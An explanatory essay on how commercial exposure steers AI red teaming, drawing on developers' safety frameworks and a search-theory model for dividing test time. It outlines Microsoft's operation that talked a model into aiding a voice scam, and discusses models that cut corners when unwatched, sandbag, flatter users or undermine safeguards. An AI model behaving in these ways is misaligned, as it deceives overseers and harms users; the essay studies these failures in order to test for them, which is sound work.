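# Blind spots when commercial exposure decides which AI failures get searched for

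## What is red teaming, and what does it mean for commercial exposure to steer it?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its flaws before others do. AI developers red-team their models before release, but they don't have time to try everything, so they have to choose what to test first. A team with three weeks left before it ships a chat assistant could use that time to try to provoke offensive output, to try to extract private data, or to investigate a tendency one engineer noticed, where the model seems to cut corners when its instructions mention that nobody will check the work. Offensive output ends up in screenshots and scares off advertisers. A data leak brings lawsuits and perhaps a fine. No customer has complained about the corner-cutting, and possibly none will.

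Most managers would put the corner-cutting last, and they could defend that choice. But if team after team searches for failures in order of their cost to the company, some kinds of failure may stay at the bottom of every list.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose Cold War simulations for the US government used red for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the practice after the time-sharing machines of the 1960s began holding several users' data in memory at once. RAND tried to get around the controls of some early machines. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie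 and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 report by a panel working for the US Air Force, which found that "tiger teams", forerunners of today's security red teams, had succeeded whenever they tried to break in. The term reached AI some years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and became common afterwards. Within a year of the release, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

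Red teamers who attack a computer network succeed when they gain unauthorized access, but those who attack a language model try to make it produce unwanted output, so someone first has to decide which output is unwanted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), held a workshop on AI testing whose participants agreed that the field had no best practices for this work. What counts as "breaking" a model also remained an open question. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024), a survey of industry cases and the research literature, raises similar doubts and warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

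*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised branch of the older field of computer security, so that it inherits that field's methods and experienced staff. Majumdar and colleagues would rather recover the military purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. This disagreement matters for blind spots because a red team that gets its list of failures from management will not discover what is missing from the list, however skilfully it works through it.

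Red teaming also differs from benchmarking and field testing. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model and yields a score, whereas red teamers change their approach as the model responds and produce examples of failure that are hard to compare across models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account from Microsoft, adds that red teamers attack whole products, including the software around the model, while safety benchmarks usually test the model alone. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on measuring AI's effects in the world, recommends pairing red teaming with field tests to see whether a weakness that an attacker can exploit also appears in regular use.

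An audit covers more than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor could ask why the red team had three weeks and who chose its targets. The red team may be first-party, if the model's developer does the testing, or third-party, if anyone else does.

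### What a failure costs, and whom

In penetration testing, testers are authorised to try to break into a computer system. One established method has them list the flaws they suspect, then rank each by how likely it is to exist and how easily an attacker could use it. Neither criterion includes commercial exposure, which is the harm a failure would do to the company itself through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

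Companies that want to sell shares on Wall Street must disclose much of this, because they have to tell investors what could hurt the business. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed such a document on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages deal with risk factors. One of the risks is that models may develop faster than the company can build safeguards, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Gizmodo found a warning in the prospectus of SpaceX, whose products include the chatbot Grok, that exploitative imagery from Grok might cause "user or advertiser backlash". In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says he would treat an AI system that goes rogue as an operational risk that affects shareholders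 through legal liability and tighter regulation.

Each component of commercial exposure directs attention to slightly different failures. Liability favours harms that a court can trace to the product and put a figure on, but CSET points out that harm from AI output is difficult to quantify. Regulation favours whatever the regulator lists and enforces. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team AI systems or work close to those who do. One of them, an outside expert, wrote prompts to see whether a government-developed chatbot would reproduce sensitive terms from a list of four to five thousand that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common in the industry and regulators would hardly single her firm out, so it aimed to be the "second least" compliant and put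 shareholders first.

Her firm's regulatory exposure depends on how badly its competitors behave, which is separate from how much harm its own product does. The interviews cannot establish how widespread her attitude is, because the sample is small, more than half of the participants had been red teaming for under a year, and several worked at universities. Some participants also looked past the minimum, such as a product manager in school education who wanted tests for content that was merely misleading to children, which nobody at his company would have called harmful.

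Loss to others, which economists would call an externality, is harm from a failure that falls on people outside the company and that the company does not pay for. If a chatbot leaks patients' medical records and the developer compensates them in full, the company has paid for the harm, and a ranking by exposure would have put the leak near the top. But if the chatbot invents a rumour about a shopkeeper who cannot afford a lawyer, the shopkeeper bears the harm alone. Exposure can also exceed the harm. A chatbot that swears at a journalist harms almost nobody but may still create a week of work for the company's communications department.

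Anthropic's filing has already started an argument about how far risks to investors overlap with risks to everyone else. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to produce a second kind of prospectus. Yet the filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These accounts are compatible, because a catastrophe for the public would also be one for shareholders and so belongs in a prospectus on commercial grounds alone. Ortutay quotes a passage that also covers serious incidents involving any company's frontier AI, even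 where Anthropic's own models did no harm. Smaller losses that fall on outsiders and attract little notice don't have the same commercial reason to be included. A risk section lists what management fears, and its length is poor evidence of what the company tests.

### Classes, settings and dispositions

A failure class is a kind of failure that needs its own tests. Leaking private data and flattering users are separate classes, because asking a model for strangers' phone numbers doesn't show whether it praises bad poems. Coverage is the share of known failure classes for which somebody runs or reports a test. A blind spot is a failure class that nobody searches for. Tests also vary in weight. Failing a launch-blocking test stops the release, but a developer may only track the results of other tests and release the model anyway.

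A model's deployment setting is who uses it, in what language, with what tools and for what purpose. The same model may answer a pharmacist who asks about a dose in English and a frightened parent who asks in Tagalog. A test in the first setting is weak evidence of how the model will behave in the second. One engineer whom Ren and colleagues interviewed encountered this problem with a therapy chatbot. Psychologists had seen no problem in the questionnaires, but users who received them from an AI often felt confused or dissatisfied.

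A latent disposition is a tendency in a model that shows only under certain conditions and may never appear in ordinary use. A person with a similar disposition would be a shop assistant who is honest only when the camera over the till is working. The corner-cutting model from the three-week example would also have one, if the engineer saw correctly. Testers have to guess the condition before they can observe the behaviour, and customer complaints will not help them guess.

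### Unsearched, unfound, unpublished

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a document that reports the model's tests and known risks. Suppose the card for the chat assistant doesn't mention corner-cutting. Perhaps nobody looked for it, or the team looked, found nothing and left the test out, or the team found it and the company withheld the result. Only the first case is a blind spot in the sense used here, and a reader can't tell from the card which one happened.

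It is normal for even a good red team to search and find nothing. CSET stresses that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that a system has none. The results describe what happened under particular conditions at one moment. As early as 1970, a Defense Department task force on computer security concluded that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every conceivable set of conditions. MacKenzie and Pottinger trace the search for mathematical proofs of security to that finding.

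Airport security is an opposite case, in which the search found failures but little was done about them. After the Lockerbie bombing, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a red team to smuggle forbidden items past airport screening. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a public talk about his book, the policy scholar Micah Zenko says that in the mid-1990s the team got through wherever it tried, using rudimentary tactics, and reported this up the chain of command. Very little changed. The agency could impose small fines on airlines, and arbitration reduced those to almost nothing. The team's leader became a whistleblower after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It would have been wrong to infer from the poor state of airport screening that nobody was testing it.

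Managers inside companies sometimes put milder pressure on testers. One tester told Ren and colleagues that after his team broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system, furious managers ordered the team to stop the attacks. Another said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win.

Outsiders mostly see only what companies publish. They can count what system cards contain, but a company that reports little may still have done a great deal of private testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. Zenko, whose book drew on more than 200 interviews, found private business the most secretive of the sectors he studied, partly because consultants tell only their success stories. Companies can also have legitimate reasons not to publish. CSET mentions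 trade secrets and the danger that a detailed account of how a company probes for weaknesses will help attackers. The lack of a published result therefore doesn't show that nobody looked for a failure. Showing that takes further evidence, such as a tester's account of what the team covered or a developer's own review after something went wrong.

### The question and its rivals

The claim that commercial exposure creates blind spots has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that ranking failures by commercial exposure leaves some classes with less testing than the harm they do would justify. This is almost inevitable under any ranking that departs from harm. The stronger version is that the ranking leaves whole classes with no testing at all. A single documented test, even a brief one, refutes the stronger version for that developer and that class. This difference matters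 in practice because an afternoon of half-hearted testing may well reveal a common failure, whereas with no testing, users are the first to encounter it.

Even when a class of failures really has gone unsearched, the ranking may not be the cause. Brundage and colleagues give two separate reasons why developers' internal evaluations fall short, limited foresight and misaligned incentives, and only the second involves money. Three rival explanations should be considered in each case, and they lead to different expectations.

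- **No method exists.** Nobody may know how to measure the failure. Universities and government institutes should then have the same gap as companies, and it should extend to failures that would cost a developer dearly.
- **Nobody thought of it.** The gap should then close soon after someone describes the failure in public, whether or not it costs the company anything. Scandals make poor test cases here, because a scandal informs the developer and raises its exposure on the same day. A failure that first came to light in an obscure academic paper is more telling.
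- **Researchers' own interests lay elsewhere.** CSET observes that discussions of red teaming often leave out the specialised models that scientists use, and suspects that this is a by-product of the safety field's preoccupation with powerful general-purpose systems. A gap of this sort should appear among nonprofit and academic testers as well. Interest can also fill gaps that sales would leave: concern about national security drove much of the early testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

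Commercial exposure is the better explanation when a workable test exists, the developer knows about the failure, outsiders already test for it, and the developer starts testing only when a lawsuit, a new law or a lost contract gives it a reason to.

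## How do AI developers decide what to test?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published an account of how they choose what to test. They cite harm to people, what a new model can do and how customers will use it, but none lists cost to the company as a criterion. Commercial exposure affects their choices indirectly, through the content policies that define a failure, product plans and the record of past problems.

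### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team begins each operation by deciding which vulnerabilities to target. It first asks what harm could follow once people use the product, then works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. In the team's experience, starting from attack techniques is less likely to produce findings that matter in the real world.

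The team describes each failure using five components, which it calls an ontology. The system is the model or product being tested. The actor is the person the testers imitate, either a criminal or an ordinary user. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack, from its broad stages to the exact steps. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that results.

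In one operation, the Microsoft team started from the idea that the newest language models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. They were concerned that a person could fall for a scam and lose money or control of their identity, so the actor they considered was a scammer. The testers wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and explained various persuasion tactics, and the model complied. They then connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with its target. They attributed the weakness to insufficient safety training. The operation showed that a scammer could build such a system from readily available parts, but it didn't measure how many people would fall for it.

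A ranking by commercial exposure would probably have put this test near the bottom. The victim of an automated phone scam may never have been a Microsoft customer, and she would have trouble finding out which model had spoken to her, let alone suing its maker. Microsoft's rule led the team to a harm that falls mostly on outsiders. For unwanted content, though, the red team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI define harm under the company's own standard. The categories include hate speech, self-harm and child abuse content. These all do serious damage to people and would also bring Microsoft terrible publicity, so their inclusion doesn't show whether the company was trying to protect people or its reputation.

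The Microsoft team also saves effort by skipping tests for failures that a model seems too limited to produce. Large models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, but a smaller model may not understand it. The team calls the smaller model "capability constrained" and says that testing it for such attacks would probably waste resources. Similarly, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need to be assessed for that risk. Skipping tests makes sense when a failure depends on an ability the model lacks, but it works poorly for hidden tendencies such as flattering users, which require very little ability. The team also warns that a model doesn't have to be state-of-the-art to do harm, because the risk depends on how it is used, and the same model might help with a short story or summarise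 patients' records.

The Microsoft team says most AI safety research assumes an attacker, though it thinks the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it. The team does test for such accidents. In one operation it asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Customers who run into a failure during normal use are the most likely to complain or leave, so developers guided by commercial exposure should test for accidents a good deal. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, also hurt companies when people post the results, but researchers' taste for clever attacks still seems to explain the focus on attackers better than commercial exposure does.

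### What OpenAI weighs before outside testers arrive

Before outside experts red-team its models, OpenAI identifies possible risks and ranks them, a process called threat modelling. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list four things that can inform the ranking: the new abilities developers expect a model to have, past problems with content policy, expected uses, and relevant context. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misinformation and bias were higher priorities.

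Developers also test for the new abilities they expect a model to have. This is the least commercial of the four factors, and it leads them to look for dangers such as help with biology or hacking, whether or not any customer cares about them. It does little to help them find failures unrelated to a gain in ability, such as a change in how readily the model agrees with people.

Of these factors, past policy trouble comes closest to ranking failures by commercial exposure. It favours failures that someone has already noticed and that a written rule covers, which will often be the ones that brought complaints or bad press. Those failures may well be harmful too, but this factor doesn't raise the priority of a type of failure with no history, however much damage it does.

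Expected uses follow the product plan. If OpenAI expects people to ask a model about medicine, it has an obvious reason to test for medical errors, and its interests mostly match those of users. A product plan is less informative about unintended uses, or about people who never use the product, such as a shopkeeper who is the subject of a rumour invented by a chatbot. Context could cover almost anything, such as an election due soon after the release, so its effect depends on who does the ranking.

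At OpenAI, internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that this is because they see the early results and know how the model was built, and that outside experts can then broaden the list. Testers of GPT-4o's speech features, for example, found that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI classed this as a newly discovered risk and developed safeguards and tests for it. Staff also check whether an existing policy covers each example that testers bring back. Where none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. The company can therefore decide that something a tester found isn't a failure.

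### Google DeepMind's priorities in 2024

Outside commitments played a larger part at Google DeepMind, at least in its account of testing Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found risks by researching what might go wrong and by monitoring what had gone wrong with AI systems already in use. The company then decided which risks to take first based on its internal governance priorities and its commitments to others, including the voluntary ones that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. It also drew on its foresight research and on earlier releases, which suggested that users would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs.

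A public promise creates commercial exposure because breaking it is embarrassing, but here a government had helped choose the subject, so the exposure concerned something other than sales. Internal review also led to testing in new areas. When a council of senior staff reviewed early models that handled both images and text, it found that the company lacked good ways to measure discrimination across combinations of the two. Researchers then adopted some existing tests and developed others. The lack of a method seems to explain that gap in testing. Weidinger and colleagues expected other gaps to remain, and wrote that some risks would probably turn out to have been "underestimated or missed altogether".

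They also proposed dividing evaluations among developers, governments and others according to who is best placed to do each kind. This is reasonable as long as somebody does each one. A developer that leaves the wider social effects of its model to outsiders has a blind spot in its own testing, and whether the outsiders cover it depends on their budgets.

### Short of time

Actual testing can differ from the plan. Feffer and Sinha compared six red-teaming exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Crowdworkers and members of the public usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was an easy way to get harmful output, and areas that needed more elaborate attacks "may remain completely untested". Subject experts had far more freedom,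 and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release.

The testers who went back to easy areas did so because they had been asked for harmful output and were short of time, not to protect anyone's revenue. Money matters earlier, when the company decides how many hours of testing to pay for and whether to hire experts. Automation can also narrow the search. When developers use one language model to attack another, they need a classifier to recognise the offensive replies. Feffer and Sinha point out that developers train these classifiers on existing collections of offensive text, which contain only certain kinds of offensive content.

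All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and Sinha suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outside teams may recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it. Feffer and Sinha worked from public reports, so they couldn't count tests that companies kept private.

A survey of 104 papers on attacking generative AI gives some support to an explanation for gaps other than commercial exposure. Of those papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with failures that everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaking private information. Data leaks are among the most expensive failures a company can have, so one would expect more papers about them if commercial exposure had set the research agenda.

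### Tests that no customer asked for

The best evidence against the commercial account is in the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which set out the catastrophic risks they will look for and what they will do if they find them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies followed. California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks in their laws. The first tests therefore came before the law required them, and customers seem unlikely to have asked for them.

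OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule. OpenAI tracks a risk, meaning that it measures the relevant ability for each major new model, if the risk meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. It is measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
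4. It is new. Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

None of the criteria refers to OpenAI's own losses. The third goes well beyond what an ordinary ranking by exposure would produce, because once a disaster has bankrupted a company, further deaths do not add to its losses. The tests can also block a launch, since a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category cannot go on sale until OpenAI judges that its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

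Three categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", for which it is still working out threats and tests, because it said nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This leaves a gap in measuring one of the most severe risks, though OpenAI still checks that its models refuse dangerous requests about such weapons. Other research categories include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and undermining safeguards. Both involve hidden tendencies that customers might never notice.

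OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would continue to study persuasion, restrict political campaigning with its tools and investigate misuse. This explanation may be right, but OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same revision, so they are not independent evidence of why it dropped the category.

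Google DeepMind instead expanded its framework. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second also addressed deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). The third, from September 2025, included harmful manipulation, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of that version. The company includes a risk if a model could enable severe harm without countermeasures. In April 2026 it added an earlier warning stage. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new "tracked capability levels" trigger assessment once a risk becomes significant, before it becomes critical. Commercial exposure alone does not easily explain why two large developers selling similar products made opposite decisions about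 manipulation within six months.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list in May 2026, when the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But listing manipulation has not led to a test that could block a launch, which suggests that regulators can more easily make a company name a risk than search for it. OpenAI sets out three levels of risk for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

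Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no checklist for admitting a risk. The policy concerns the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company wants to confine it to the catastrophic risks it considers most important. The July 2026 version contains four thresholds:

- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with novel ones
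- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that might carry out sabotage, deliberately or not
- the automation of research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security

Under the last of these, Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It says AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems and is "more tractable to assess", and that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. The first two reasons concern convenience of measurement and the third concerns harm, while none concerns sales.

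These lists have changed repeatedly. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and split its threshold for AI research in two, according to its notes on the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further revisions to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. It also has more than sixty pages on whether the company's models might be misaligned, and system cards now report tests for misalignment too.

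Competition more clearly influences what the companies do with test results. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic used to promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. A company under competitive pressure can keep testing for a danger but respond less strictly when it finds one.

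### Costs the companies accepted, and how exposure catches up

Searching for catastrophic risks can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watched. These steps followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to do so.

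A developer that tested only to protect sales probably would not have looked so hard for a reason to delay its own product. The timing complicates this, because an incident involving another company also creates commercial exposure. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It widened the coverage after the incident.

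Tests that began without a commercial motive can also acquire one. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that it had written in the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, that the model itself had probably not met the threshold. Anthropic already had its own reasons to measure the speed of AI research. Now that the result is in a securities filing, investors have a reason to care whether it is accurate, and an error could cost the company money.

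### Where harm and cost separate

The likely real-world harm from an AI failure roughly matches its cost to the company when the harm is visible and traceable to the product, and the victims are customers or can sue, as with leaked medical records. The cost falls short of the harm when the victims are outsiders, as in the automated scam, or when the damage exceeds anything the company could pay. Developers have run tests in both cases that their commercial exposure alone would hardly justify.

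It is harder to tell which tests would catch less dramatic harms. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold, which would leave them to methods such as product red teaming, where past complaints and expected uses help decide what to test first. But a failure can be too small or gradual to count as a catastrophic risk and still have no record of complaints. Suppose a chatbot's praise makes millions of people slightly worse at judging their own work. No single conversation does much damage, the effect is hard to measure, and many users may enjoy the praise. This harm would fail at least the second of OpenAI's five criteria and probably the third. Whether product testing caught it would depend on a tester thinking of it. The excessive flattery that OpenAI's launch tests missed in April 2025 was a similar failure.

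## Why would ranking by exposure leave some failures with no testing at all?

When testing time is short, the most efficient plan often gives the lowest-ranked classes of failure no time at all, rather than a little. A tester may therefore never look for a failure they have thought of and believe could be serious. A company that counts only its own losses can give no time to a class that would get nearly half the testing time if it counted everyone's losses.

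### How to divide a search

The mathematics comes from search theory, the study of how to look for things when time is limited. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) examined how to divide search effort. Searchers have since used the theory to look for the sunken submarine USS Scorpion and the flight recorders of Air France Flight 447. A red team with a long list of failure classes has much the same problem as a ship's crew with a large area of seabed to search and a few weeks of fuel.

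For red teaming, each class needs three numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the AI model has a serious flaw of this class.
- *L* is the loss if the team misses the flaw.
- *a* measures how quickly testing finds the flaw, if it exists.

After *t* weeks of testing, the chance of having found an existing flaw is 1 − exp(−*a*·*t*), which is known as Koopman's law of random search. If *a* is 0.2, the chance is 63% after five weeks and 86% after ten, so the second five weeks add only 23 percentage points. Iida (1984) uses the same formula for a target hidden in one of several boxes, with a different reward for each box. In red teaming, the reward is the avoided loss, and more than one box may hold a flaw.

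If the company fixes whatever it finds, testing a class for *t* weeks prevents an expected loss of *p*·*L*·(1 − exp(−*a*·*t*)). The team wants to maximize the total across all classes without exceeding its budget.

To find the best split, consider what a little more time in one class would add. After *t* weeks in a class, further testing prevents loss at a rate of

*a*·*p*·*L*·exp(−*a*·*t*) per week.

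The rate starts at *a*·*p*·*L* and falls as testing goes on. If another day on data leaks would prevent more loss than the last day on offensive output, the team should move a day across. It should keep moving time until the last day spent in every tested class is worth the same. Call that common rate λ, the cut-off. If the starting rate of a class is below λ, even its first day is worth less than the day the team would have to take from somewhere else, so the class gets nothing. In symbols:

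*t* = (1/*a*)·ln(*a*·*p*·*L*/λ) if *a*·*p*·*L* is greater than λ, and *t* = 0 otherwise.

A larger budget of weeks lets the team work further down the list, which lowers the cut-off λ. *The Theory of Search* (Charnes and Cooper, 1958) treats the division of search effort as a convex programming problem. In such problems, a plan that no small change can improve is also the best plan overall, so a team that has reached the split above can't do better by rearranging its weeks more drastically.

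### An example with 20 weeks

Suppose a company has 20 weeks to test a chat assistant for three classes of failure: offensive output, data leaks, and latent dispositions, such as a tendency to cut corners when nobody will check the work. As an illustration, say that a missed flaw in either of the first two classes causes a loss of 10 units, all of which falls on the company. A missed latent disposition causes a total loss of 100 units, of which only 10 fall on the company.

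| | Offensive output | Data leaks | Latent disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flaw, *p* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Speed of detection, *a* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Loss to the company | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss to everyone | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Starting rate for the company | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Starting rate for everyone | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Company's best split, in weeks | 10.6 | 9.4 | 0 |
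| Best split for everyone, in weeks | 5.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

The company's cut-off is about 0.12. Even after ten weeks on offensive output, another week there is worth more than twice as much to the company as the first week on the disposition. The company would start testing for the disposition only when the cut-off fell to 0.05. By then it would be spending 15 weeks on offensive output and almost 14 on leaks, so its total budget would have to exceed about 29 weeks.

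The split that is best overall lowers the chance of catching a flaw in offensive output from 88% to 69%, and for data leaks from 85% to 61%. It raises the chance of catching the disposition, if the model has it, from zero to 38%. Counting everyone's losses, this split prevents an expected 9.7 units of harm, compared with 7.8 under the company's plan. But the company itself would be about 1.5 units worse off, so it has no commercial reason to adopt it.

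If the company had to bear 20 of the 100 units of loss instead of 10, it would still spend no time testing for the disposition. It would start testing only once its share passed about 24 units, and at 50 units it would spend 4.8 weeks. A regulator who doubled the penalty and saw no new tests might conclude that penalties don't work, even though a larger penalty would have led to testing.

Each extra class that resembles offensive output also adds 15 weeks to the budget the company needs before it does any work on the disposition. Better tools reduce that budget. If automation doubled the speed of detection in all three classes, the company would devote about 3.7 of its 20 weeks to the disposition, even if it cared no more about outsiders than before.

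### When the company's ranking is the right one

Bearing part of the loss distorts the ranking only when the company's share differs between classes. In the example, the company pays the whole loss for offensive output and leaks but only a tenth for the disposition. If it instead paid a fifth of the loss in every class, every starting rate and the cut-off would shrink to a fifth, and the split would stay the same.

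But that result depends on a fixed budget, and companies also choose how much testing to buy. Suppose a week of testing costs 0.31 units. Twenty weeks would then be best for everyone together. A company that bears half the loss in every class ranks the classes correctly, but it would stop after 3.6 weeks, having tested only for offensive output and leaks. The disposition would go untested because the company bought too few weeks, even though it divided them as an impartial tester would have.

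A tester who counts all the harm can also give a class zero weeks. Suppose the disposition were so hard to detect that *a* was 0.01, which means that 20 weeks of testing would find it only 18% of the time. Its starting rate for everyone would be 0.1, below the cut-off of about 0.12, so even this tester would leave it alone, and commercial exposure would not be the cause of the gap. When no good method exists, the sensible response is to work on a better test, because raising *a* from 0.01 to 0.05 would increase the testing time from zero to 9.5 weeks. A company has less reason to pay for that work if most of the benefit goes to others, so poor methods and commercial exposure can contribute to the same gap.

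The formula shows that competent planning can produce a blind spot, but actual testing is less orderly. A tester looking for data leaks may notice that the model cuts corners, so a class given no time of its own may still get some accidental scrutiny. But many tests take weeks to build before they can find anything, which makes a brief look at a neglected class less worthwhile than the formula implies. Managers also don't allocate time by formula, and one who gives every class an afternoon out of caution leaves no class with zero time. Only developers' own explanations of why they run their tests could show how common such caution is.

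### Losses larger than the company

The argument so far has put no limit on the company's loss, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out the consequences for people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. In his example, someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

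The same limit applies to *L*. Suppose the courts would hold the company liable for all 100 units of harm from the latent disposition, but the company is worth only 50. Treating each loss separately, it would spend 4.8 weeks on the disposition instead of 9.5. If it were worth 24 units or less, it would spend none. Because of the limit, a disaster that costs ten times what the company is worth also ranks no higher than an equally likely and equally detectable one that only just bankrupts it.

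In Shavell's analysis, care is a cost that lowers the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, where injurers pay whenever they cause harm, those with assets below a certain level take no care at all. Above that level, care increases with assets. A company in financial trouble therefore has less reason to look for expensive failures than it had when it was doing well.

The negligence rule weakens this effect. Under that rule, injurers who take due care owe nothing, so care removes their liability instead of just making it less likely. Shavell found that injurers will then take efficient care even when their assets are somewhat below the harm they could cause. If courts came to regard a particular test as part of due care, a developer might run it even though it could never pay for the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Insurance is only a partial remedy. A person with $30,000 who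 insures against a $100,000 loss spends seven-tenths of the premium on covering money he would never have had to pay, so he may reasonably decide not to buy the policy.

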